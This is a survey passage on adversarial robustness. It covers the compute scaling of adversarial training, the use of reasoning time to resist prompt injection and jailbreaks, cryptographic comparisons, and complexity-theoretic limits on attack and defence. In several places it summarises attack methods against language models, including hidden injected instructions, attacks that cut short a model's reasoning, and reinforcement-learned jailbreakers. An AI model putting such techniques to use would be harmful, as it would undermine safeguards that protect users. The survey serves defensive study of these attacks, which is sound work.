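| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

At an exponent of 0.60, defending a model ten times as large takes about four times as much computation. Pretraining it takes ten times as much, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. An attack with a fixed number of rounds also takes ten times as much, so the defender's position relative to the attacker improves with model size. The preregistered rule counted this as established only if the adjusted interval ended below 0.9, and the interval for WordLength narrowly missed that threshold.

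On the spam task, the defence used about 0.3% of the pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. With 200-token emails, that is enough compute for roughly 800 attacks of 128 rounds on the smallest model and 80 on the largest. The defence for the most robust image classifier used as much compute as 67.5 million attacks of 100 steps. The comparison is unfair to the image defence, which involved training a whole network from scratch and covered a broader set of attacks, but the gap is enormous.

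The attacker still has the advantage at these sizes. After training, about one attack in ten succeeds, so an attacker who can move on to another email after each failure needs about ten attacks per success. Eight successes take as much computation as the whole defence of the largest model. If the trend continued, a single attack would take as much computation as the defence at about 150 trillion weights, but the 95% interval for the exponent gives a range of about 5 trillion to a million trillion.

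The overall exponent may also be too low. Howe and colleagues trained small models for more rounds than large ones, and against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated the small models' totals. The four smallest models shared a training schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the overall exponent is too low.

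The choice of training attack mattered even more than size. Models trained against RandomToken never reached the 10% target on any task, and GCG still succeeded against even the most robust of them 15% to 35% of the time. An exponent estimated for one kind of training therefore can't predict how well another will work.

### Spending computation on each answer

A defender can also use more computation when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*.

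In one set of tests, the model received a maths problem and a marked passage with an instruction to ignore it. The attacker wrote the passage to try to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second model that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although it had no training against these attacks.

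Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the next three and 22.6 at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues found several exceptions:

- Longer reasoning hardly helped when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule.
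- Some attacks made the model reason less, which worked especially well on o1-mini.
- Unusually long reasoning could be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.
- Adversarial images remained effective. According to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the most reasoning tested reduced their success rate only from 46% to 39%.

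Longer reasoning also helps some open models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of hidden instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning did not clearly help against openly harmful requests.

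If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1.5 attempts on average at the lower limit and 4 at the higher one. To make the attacker need 2.6 times as many attempts, the owner may have to generate up to 160 times as many reasoning tokens on every request, including harmless ones. Attackers who run the model themselves would also have to generate the extra tokens, and those who pay for its output would have to pay for them.

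The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning avoided the injected instructions, whatever its final answer. This rate fell from about 90% to below 20% for a model with 14 billion weights as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token gives the model another chance to write something the attacker wants, though this does little harm if the attacker needs the model to act on what it writes.

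Against image attacks, the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on how robust the model already is. McDonald and colleagues used PGD to make models repeat an insult written in a picture, with and without an instruction to ignore any text in it. The instruction didn't help an ordinary model, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attack much further from success. In another test, a reasoning model gained little from thinking longer until the researchers made its image-processing part more robust. Computation at answer time may therefore add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

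Results for other attacks are mixed. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of nine reasoning models withstood repeated pressure to change their answers better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), extra reasoning protected OpenAI's models against one type of jailbreak but gave several other models inconsistent protection or made them more vulnerable. Fortune (2025) describes an attack that fills a model's reasoning with harmless material. Its success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with long reasoning.

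Fixed tests can also make reasoning models look much safer than they are. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), standard jailbreaks worked on the open model GPT-OSS-20B 12% of the time, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 94% of the time. Training the model further to keep its internal activations similar whether or not a request is disguised reduced the attacker's success rate to 1%.

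## Why is fooling a network so much easier than breaking a cipher?

An attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form, and tries a wrong AES key on it, learns only that the key is wrong. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces an output that agrees with the real encrypted message on about half its bits, the same as a key picked at random.

If a nearly correct key gave a nearly correct output, AES would be useless. An attacker could flip one key bit at a time, keep each flip that brought the output closer to the correct one, and recover the whole 128-bit key in about 129 trials instead of $2^{128}$.

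Someone attacking a network, unlike someone attacking a cipher, can tell when a failed attempt has come closer to working. A change that lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 98% hasn't fooled the network, but it shows which direction to change the image. The input gradient provides this information for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image at once.

The network's attacker also has more targets, because any permitted change that produces a wrong label will do, whereas a few encrypted blocks normally fit only one key. Some images are also much easier to attack than others, while all AES keys are about equally hard to find. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, reports that one white-box attack needed an average of 82 iterations per CIFAR-10 image but only 3.6 on the 20 easiest. When a simple rule was used to choose images, finding 20 adversarial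 examples took 1.22 times the minimum number of iterations, compared with 20 times the minimum when images were chosen at random.

### A network has no key

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. They often also let the attacker use the encryption function freely, in a chosen-plaintext attack, or the decryption function, in a chosen-ciphertext attack (Evans, 2019, *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*). A good cipher withstands both attacks because the key stays secret.

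A published network has no secret key, so the attacker can compute anything the owner can. Even private weights make a poor key, because a surrogate that only resembles the target is often good enough for crafting adversarial examples, whereas a nearly correct AES key is useless. Weights are also harder to replace after a leak, since the owner must train the network again rather than generate 128 new random bits, and adversarial examples for the old network may fool the new one too.

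### Success rates and amounts of work

Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, compares the success rates of attacks in three fields, with credit to Evans.

| Field | Attack success rate | Broken if |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Systems security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

These figures are probabilities of success and don't measure how much work an attack takes. The figure for cryptography is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try. The figure for machine learning appears to mean that an attack works about half the time, and each attack may take hundreds of gradient steps. *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017) has an earlier version of the table, which gives the probability that random guessing succeeds and puts machine learning at $2^{-11}$ and $2^{-6}$.

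The work needed for an attack is the expected number of tries times the work per try. For AES-128, this is about $2^{143}$ logic gates. If half of all attacks succeed and the attacker can switch to another image after a failure, fooling a network takes two attacks on average. For WideResNet-70-16, a large image classifier, two attacks of 100 steps take about $2^{45}$ FLOPs. Even if each FLOP takes 10,000 gates, that is only about $2^{58}$ gates. Breaking the cipher therefore takes about $2^{85}$ times as much work, though the success rates alone suggest an even larger gap.

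The cryptographers' standard in the last column of the table is so strict that, taken literally, it already counts AES-128 as broken, because the best attacks save about two bits. Nobody can carry out those attacks, since $2^{126}$ encryptions are as infeasible as $2^{128}$. Machine learning has no such gap between a formal break and a practical one, because the only improvement on a success rate of one half is to succeed every time.

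The most robust CIFAR-10 network does slightly better than the table suggests. AutoAttack fools it on 21% of the images it classifies correctly, a rate between $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-2}$. But ordinary mistakes limit how far this rate can fall. Even without an attack, the best undefended networks misclassify 0.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, which is more than $2^{-8}$. Reaching the $2^{-32}$ of systems security would mean one error in about four billion images.

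Researchers also disagree about what a robust network should do. Cryptographers have precise definitions of security, such as semantic security, under which someone who intercepts an encrypted message gains no advantage from having it. In adversarial machine learning, the perturbation budget only approximates what people would notice. Carlini describes the field as "crypto pre-Shannon", after Claude Shannon, who gave the study of ciphers a mathematical foundation in the 1940s. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasts AES, which took cryptographers less than six years and is "basically perfect", with defences against adversarial examples, which undergraduates were still breaking after more than six years of research.

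### Training needs partial credit too

A defender would find it hard to train a network that doesn't reveal whether a small change to the input brings an attack closer to success. Gradient descent relies on similar feedback during training, when it looks for small changes to the weights that reduce the loss.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studied this with parities. Each input is a list of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. Flipping any bit in that set reverses the label, so a rule that is wrong about only one position predicts no better than chance.

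They proved that the training gradient contains almost no information about which rule is the right one. Let $p(x)$ be the network's output, $h(x) = \pm 1$ the correct label, and $g(x)$ the rate at which the output changes with one weight. With a squared loss, the only part of the gradient for that weight that depends on the hidden rule is the average of $h(x)\,g(x)$ over all inputs. There are $2^d$ possible rules, and their labels are uncorrelated with one another. The squares of these averages, added up over all the rules, therefore equal the average of $g(x)^2$, and each rule gets only a $1/2^d$ share of it on average. For the whole gradient, this gives

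$$\mathrm{Var} \leq \frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where the variance measures how much the gradient differs from rule to rule, and $G^2$ bounds the average squared length of the output's gradient. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help.

With $d = 30$, the informative part of the gradient is about $G/33{,}000$. Estimating the gradient from $n$ examples adds noise of about $G/\sqrt{n}$, so the trainer needs roughly a billion examples before the informative part is as large as the noise. With $d = 128$, the length of an AES key, the informative part is $2^{-64}$ of $G$, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

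In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLUs did no better than guessing at around $d = 30$. The network was large enough to represent any parity, but training failed because the gradient was uninformative.

A second experiment shows how much partial credit helps. Each input was a set of small pictures of sloping lines, and the label was whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. When the researchers trained only on the final label, learning slowed sharply as they added pictures and eventually stopped. When they also trained part of the network to recognise the slope of each line, the network learned much faster.

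The theorem concerns gradients with respect to the weights, not the input, so it doesn't prove that every trainable network is easy to attack. But it suggests why ordinary training produces networks with slopes, because gradient descent is good at finding functions it can approach gradually.

Removing useful gradients also wouldn't be enough to make a network secure, because an attacker could still find errors by random guessing if they were common. For example, a network that computed the parity of a random subset of its input bits would give an attacker no sign of getting closer to an error, but flipping a randomly chosen input bit would change its answer half the time.

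Cipher keys must also be hard to find without gradients. Gaussian elimination, a standard method from linear algebra, recovers a hidden parity from little more than $d$ correctly labelled examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and training starts from specially designed weights, which don't depend on the hidden rule. Cipher designers have to defend against all of these methods, so removing the gradient, which stops only one of them, isn't enough.

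However, a defender can write some parts of a system by hand instead of training them by gradient descent. For example, they can attach a handwritten cryptographic check to a trained network.

### Attacking a network is NP-complete

Complexity theory seems to contradict the argument above. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. Breaking a cipher and attacking a network are both in NP, because a guessed key is easy to check and one forward pass checks an adversarial example. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

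*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved the same for finding adversarial examples. In theory, then, attacking a network is at least as hard in the worst case as breaking a cipher.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the solver has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. For a puzzle with $n$ variables, the construction works as follows:

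1. The input has $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each variable. A number above 1/2 means true.
2. The original input has every number at 1/2 and the budget is 1/2, so the attacker can choose any values from 0 to 1.
3. The network gives the original input the label 0. It gives any other input the label 1 if the values solve the puzzle, and 0 if they don't.

An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network gets its true-or-false behaviour from pairs of ReLUs:

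$$\mathrm{step}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \mu)}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest possible difference between two inputs. This function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $\mu$ and is flat everywhere else, so an attacker has almost no slope to follow. One could even write the search for an AES key as such a puzzle, and the adversarial examples of the resulting network would reveal the key.

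Training on photographs does not produce networks like those in the 3-SAT construction. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it shows that some networks are hard to attack (assuming P and NP differ), but not that typical ones are. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), which supplies a step missing from Katz and colleagues' proof, notes that the construction produces "a very specific class of neural networks".

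The worst case remains hard even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with one layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks that take a single number as input and have layers only four units wide.

The hardness of exact verification doesn't depend on perfectly tuned weights either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds random noise to every weight and shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact method is fast on average for every starting network. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

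In that proof, each satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the network's output, so the attacker can see partial progress. Random choices satisfy seven clauses in eight on average, but the attacker succeeds only by satisfying more than 95% of them, and it is NP-hard to tell whether that is possible. A gradient is therefore not enough when the target is close to the maximum. Trained networks are easy to attack because the attacker has a gradient to follow and the label usually changes long before the loss reaches its maximum.

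NP-completeness wouldn't be enough for a cipher either, because a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. The worst-case results also rest on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report rumours of unpublished AI results in this area. OpenAI says its models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the hardest 3-SAT puzzles take exponential time (Science Official, *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*, 2026). If that is correct, even the worst cases are somewhat easier than assumed.

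### How close ordinary attacks come to the best possible one

Exact methods can sometimes handle real networks despite the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in one network would mean checking $2^{300}$ cases, but their program could ignore many of the ReLUs, and it proved several safety properties.

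Marro and Lombardi used another exact solver, MIPVerify, to measure how close quick attacks come to finding the smallest change that alters a network's answer. They computed that change for about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then ran seven quick methods, including FGSM, PGD and random noise, and kept the smallest successful change that any of them found.

The smallest change the quick methods found was, on average, 2.04% to 4.65% larger than the true minimum, depending on the dataset and settings. If a change of 8 levels per pixel value is enough, an attacker using these methods might need 8.2 or 8.4. On CIFAR-10, the difference was below one level for more than 98% of images. The faster settings did about as well as the slower ones and took about eight hours on a single desktop computer. The slower attacks and the exact solver, including test runs, took about 45,000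 processor-core hours.

The networks were tiny, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 weights, and the ordinarily trained ones were only 48% to 56% accurate on CIFAR-10. The averages also leave out 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images because the solver couldn't establish the exact minimum for them. The quick methods may do worst on those images. The results are still good evidence that, on small trained networks, an attacker loses very little by using a quick method instead of solving the NP-complete problem exactly.

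### "Exists" and "exists for all"

Marro and Lombardi also proved that making a network robust is, in the worst case, harder than attacking it. The attacker has to show that

$$\exists\, x' : \; f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $x'$ is within the budget. One successful image is enough. The defender has to find weights $\theta$ such that

$$\exists\, \theta \;\; \forall\, x' : \; f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x).$$

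Checking an attacker's solution takes a single forward pass, but checking a defender's means ruling out every permitted $x'$, which is as hard as attacking the network. Problems of this "exists for all" form belong to the class $\Sigma_2^P$, and robust training is complete for this class even when the network must be robust on only one image. Most computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems harder than any in NP.

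The proof again builds a network around a logic puzzle, but divides the variables into two groups. The defender sets one group through the weights, and the attacker sets the other through the image. The network is robust if the defender can choose values that defeat every choice the attacker could make.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. They point out that "exists for all" puzzles are also much harder than ordinary ones in practice. But the theorem compares two worst cases, and trained networks are far from the worst case for attackers. A defender can easily make an ordinary network robust on a single image by setting the last layer's weights to zero, so that the network always gives the same answer. The difficulty is making it both robust and accurate on many images, and the theorem doesn't require accuracy.

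The need to withstand every attack also can't fully explain the difference from ciphers, because a cipher has to withstand every feasible attack too. But a cipher's designer can scramble the data in any way that the key can undo, while a classifier's designer needs a function that agrees with people about what is in a picture, and has to learn it from examples.

### Counter-Attack: checking each image before answering

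Marro and Lombardi show that a defender can reverse the asymmetry by acting when the model is used instead of during training. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each image. If some change within $\epsilon$ would alter the label, it flags the image and gives no answer. A person or a slower system can then handle that image.

This works because distance is symmetric. If an attacker moves an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to a misclassified image $x'$, then $x$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x'$ and has a different label. The check on $x'$ therefore succeeds, so Counter-Attack flags every adversarial example within the budget.

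An attacker willing to make a larger change has to find a misclassified image with no differently labelled image within $\epsilon$ of it. This "exists for all" problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, while the defender's check is only NP-hard.

Every answer requires an exact attack, which takes a lot of computation. The experiments used tiny networks and allowed the solver up to two hours for its main run on each image. Even so, on one CIFAR-10 network with 11,330 weights, it established the exact minimum for only 56% of images.

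Counter-Attack also flags harmless images that happen to lie near a decision boundary. With an ordinary network and the usual perturbation budget, it would flag nearly all harmless images. With the most robust CIFAR-10 network, it would flag at least 20% of the test images, because AutoAttack has already found adversarial examples for that many. An attacker can also force it to refuse an image that starts within $2\epsilon$ of the boundary by moving the image up to $\epsilon$ closer.

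The defender could replace the exact attack with a quick one such as PGD. With a 100-step check, each answer would still take about 200 times as much computation as a forward pass. The check would flag an image only when there is a real adversarial example nearby, but it could miss some of these examples. Marro and Lombardi measured their errors of 2% to 5% on ordinary test images, while an attacker who knows which check the defender runs can search for misclassified images that it fails to flag.

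## Could a defence rest on a problem that attackers cannot solve?

In principle, a classifier could be safe in the way a cipher is, because a successful attack takes too much computation to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define this kind of safety through a game, as cryptographers do for ciphers:

1. The defender trains a classifier.
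2. The defender draws a fresh example and gives it to the attacker, along with its correct label.
3. The attacker, who can run the classifier and draw more examples, submits a changed version.

The attacker wins if the change is within the perturbation budget and the classifier gives a wrong label without flagging the input as suspicious.

A classifier has computational robustness if no efficient attacker can make it err much more often than it does on ordinary inputs. This property is interesting when an attacker with unlimited computation would often succeed, because adversarial examples then exist but are too hard for efficient attackers to find. Proofs of robustness usually assume an unlimited attacker, so they count even these examples against a defence.

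"Efficient" means polynomial-time, as in the definition of P, which is a loose standard. An attack that takes $n^{10}$ steps on an input of length $n$ counts as efficient, even though that is about $2^{116}$ steps for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Data for which an efficient attack always exists

For some kinds of data, a classifier cannot be made robust even against attackers with limited computing power. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) shows this for inputs whose $n$ coordinates are independent. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can raise its error rate to 99% by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates. The attacker needs the classifier's answers, the correct labels and a supply of fresh inputs, but not the classifier's weights or gradients.

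Suppose each input is 3,072 fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, and the classifier is wrong whenever an input has more than 1,600 ones. It is then wrong on about 1% of inputs. A typical input has 1,536 ones, so changing 65 of its zeros to ones causes an error. For 99% of inputs, changing 129 zeros, or about 4% of the coordinates, is enough.

The errors in this example all lie in an obvious direction, but the theorem also covers errors scattered in any other pattern. Mathematicians already knew, from the same kind of argument as in the isoperimetry theorems of 2018, that almost every input must be close to an error. The theorem added an efficient way to find the nearby error, which researchers call computational concentration of measure.

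*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) improved the attack. The new version goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates how likely an error would be if it kept the coordinates settled so far and filled in the rest at random. It changes the current coordinate if another value would raise that chance by a large enough factor. The attacker can use these estimates to measure progress towards an error, which a single right or wrong answer doesn't show.

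If the classifier's original error rate is $p$ and the attack may fail on a fraction $q$ of inputs, the number of changes is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{n \ln \frac{1}{pq}},$$

which is the best possible order. With $p$ and $q$ both at 1%, reducing the original error rate to one in a million raises this bound by only 41%. The attack does take more computation when errors are rarer, but only by a power of $1/p$. The 2018 attack needed an original error rate well above $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the new one also works at much lower rates, such as $1/n$.

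Etesami and colleagues also proved that an attacker needs exponentially many queries if they choose all of them in advance or test only inputs within the permitted distance of the original. The efficient attack therefore has to test inputs beyond that distance to find an error within it.

In both attacks, distance is the number of coordinates changed (the Hamming distance), and each changed coordinate may take any value. The attacks cover random bits, numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise. The 2019 paper also covers a weighted distance, in which some coordinates count more than others, and Gaussian data with a limit on the sum of the changes.

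These theorems do not cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent and the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows only a slight change to each pixel. Independence lets the attacker change one coordinate and leave the later ones as they were. If those later coordinates depended on it, the attacker might have to change many of them too, and the result could be far from the original.

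Independence is a more natural assumption for training sets, whose examples are often drawn separately from the same source. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody applied their method to training sets too. Suppose a training method has some constant chance of producing a model that misclassifies a particular test input. An attacker can raise that chance to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ training examples with other correctly labelled ones. For 50,000 images, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 224. But the attacker has to run the training method many times to choose the replacements, so the attack, though described as efficient, could take a lot of computation against a large network.

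### Attaching a signature to each input

The negative results do not rule out computational robustness on other kinds of data, and Garg and colleagues proved that it is possible. Their construction uses digital signatures, which are short strings that only the holder of a private signing key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public verification key.

Take any image classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The construction turns each image into a longer input:

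1. Generate a new pair of keys for this image.
2. Sign the image with the signing key.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that a reader can recover the key even if some of the encoded bits are wrong.
4. Join the image, the signature and the encoded key into one input, with the same label as before.

The new classifier recovers the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier passes the image to the old network and returns its answer. Otherwise it flags the input.

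An attacker who changes only the signature can't change the old network's answer. Changing the image makes the signature invalid, and no efficient attacker can forge a new one for the same key. The attacker could sign anything with a different pair of keys, but replacing the encoded verification key would take more changes than the budget allows.

Suppose the encoded key has 20,000 bits, the code can correct 2,000 errors, and the signature has 400 bits. The defence then holds against efficient attackers who may change up to 2,000 bits anywhere in the input. An attacker with unlimited computation could fool the old network by changing, say, 100 bits of the image, then try all $2^{400}$ possible signatures until one passed the check. This would change at most 500 bits, well under the 2,000-bit limit. Adversarial examples therefore exist close to the original input, and only the computation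 needed to forge a signature protects the classifier.

The classifier contains no secret, so the defender can publish all of it. Whoever prepares the input holds the signing key and can delete it after signing.

Some systems, such as a car reading a road sign, can't refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for these, in which the label depends on the signature. Inputs labelled 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 contain copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. To change the answer from 1 to 0, an attacker must spoil every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. To change it from 0 to 1, the attacker must forge a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can do this and fool the classifier on every input labelled 0, which is half of all inputs. The second construction works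 only for this artificial task, whereas the first can be added to any existing classifier.

### Why hard problems are necessary

Garg and colleagues showed that if attackers with unlimited computing power beat a classifier noticeably more often than efficient attackers do, some problems in NP must be hard on average, not just in the worst case. Whether such problems exist is a famous open question, so nobody can prove that a classifier has this kind of robustness without settling it.

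The proof turns the attack into a logic problem. Each problem is made by training the classifier, drawing an example and writing a formula that is true for exactly the changed inputs that stay within the budget and fool the classifier. An attacker with unlimited computing power can solve a larger share of these problems than any efficient attacker can. Combining many problems widens this gap until nearly every combined problem has a solution but efficient algorithms almost never find one. The argument only works if training, drawing examples and measuring distances are all efficient.

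A proof of computational robustness with this gap would also prove that P and NP differ, because such puzzles can exist only if they do. Defenders therefore have to rely on an unproved assumption, as cryptographers do. Even average-case hardness may not be enough for a cipher, whose designer must be able to generate hard problems together with their solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness would provide a way to do this.

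### Photographs without signatures

An ordinary photograph carries no signature, and adding one doesn't make the network better at recognising images. In the theoretical construction, anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign an adversarial image. The defence counts as successful only because the signed image is too far from the input the attacker received.

A practical version would need keys from a trusted source. Camera makers, for example, could build signing into their cameras, and a classifier could reject any file altered after signing. But ordinary resizing or compression would also invalidate the signature, and a camera would still sign a photograph of a road sign that an attacker had put stickers on. Signatures are more useful where one trusted system supplies all the inputs and an attacker can tamper with them only on their way to the classifier. No one yet knows whether image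 classification can have computational robustness without such additions.

### When hardness works against the defender

Hard problems can also stop a defender from finding a robust classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

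Human vision is evidence against the first explanation. Bubeck and colleagues gave evidence against the second by proving that if a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, a learner with unlimited computing power needs relatively few examples to find one. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

To support the third explanation, they constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn. But any method that uses only averages over the data would need exponentially many queries to learn it robustly. Many standard training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, work this way.

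*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example based on a cryptographic assumption. One class contains truly random bit strings, and the other contains the output of a generator that uses the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the two classes apart, but without them no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing. Each input also has one extra bit that gives the correct label.

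Ordinary learning is now trivial, because the classifier can read the label from the extra bit. If an attacker flips that bit, the classifier has to tell the strings themselves apart. A robust classifier exists, since the primes could be built into it, but no efficient learner can find it. The extra bit is an extreme case of the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

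Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this example. Knowing the primes helps a classifier recognise an unaltered string, but an attacker may also flip bits in the string, and the classifier then has to try undoing every possible set of flips. A string of 3,072 bits has about 4.7 million possible sets of two flips and about 2 quadrillion sets of five. They repaired the example with an error-correcting code, which lets an efficient classifier tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. Their version also needs a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

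Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, someone can use the task to build one-way functions, and hence ciphers. Under some further conditions, the task also yields a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only one person can read it. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image classification yielded public-key encryption. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that where a natural task has a robust classifier, there may be an efficient way to learn it that nobody has discovered yet.

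This argument has a gap because its definition of "hard to learn" is very strict. It requires a single efficient attacker that reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 is not hard in that sense, since adversarial training reaches about 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising that to human accuracy could still be computationally hard without yielding a new cipher.

### Either an attack or a defence

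A newer result compares attackers and defenders who have different amounts of computation. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove in the October 2026 version that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- **A transferable attack.** One procedure generates inputs without seeing any model. Every defender below a certain size gets many of these inputs wrong and can hardly tell them from ordinary ones.
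- **An adversarial defence.** The defender publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the random choices that the rule depends on private. Every attacker below a certain size either fails to fool the model often or triggers flags at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

The attacker may submit any input here, so there is no perturbation budget. "Size" means the number of logic gates a party uses, including for training, and is roughly the amount of computation. If the winning side has size $S$, the theorem covers opponents of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For $S = 10^{20}$, that is about $10^{10}$ gates.

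The proof treats the contest as a game between all attackers and all defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}$. The defender's score is the chance that it labels the attacker's input correctly, plus a measure of how well it can tell that input from an ordinary one. By the minimax theorem, each side has a best random mixture of strategies, and these mixtures give the game a definite value, which is the defender's expected score. If that value is low, the attackers' mixture does well against every defender of this size, so it is a transferable attack.

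If the value is high, the defenders' mixture does well against every small attacker. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model, then tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag the inputs the mixture would flag or those on which the mixture and the published model disagree. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, because each input has only one correct label.

The square arises because a nearly optimal mixture needs only about $\sqrt{S}$ strategies, each of size about $\sqrt{S}$, which gives a total size of about $S$.

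Some tasks allow a defence, and others allow an attack that no efficient defender can resist. Gluch and colleagues construct an example of the second kind, in which each input contains a public encryption key, a bit and an encrypted copy of the bit. The label is the bit inside the encrypted copy, which a model can normally read from the unencrypted one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts an unrelated random bit beside it. If the encryption is secure, every efficient defender is then wrong about half the time and can't detect the change. Gluch and colleagues can extend any classification task in a similar way, so that it allows such an attack but ordinary inputs keep their labels.

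A defence is possible when the task is to decide whether a number is above an unknown threshold. The defender flags any number between the largest training example known to be below the threshold and the smallest known to be above it. The label of any number outside that gap is certain, so the defence works even against attackers with unlimited resources.

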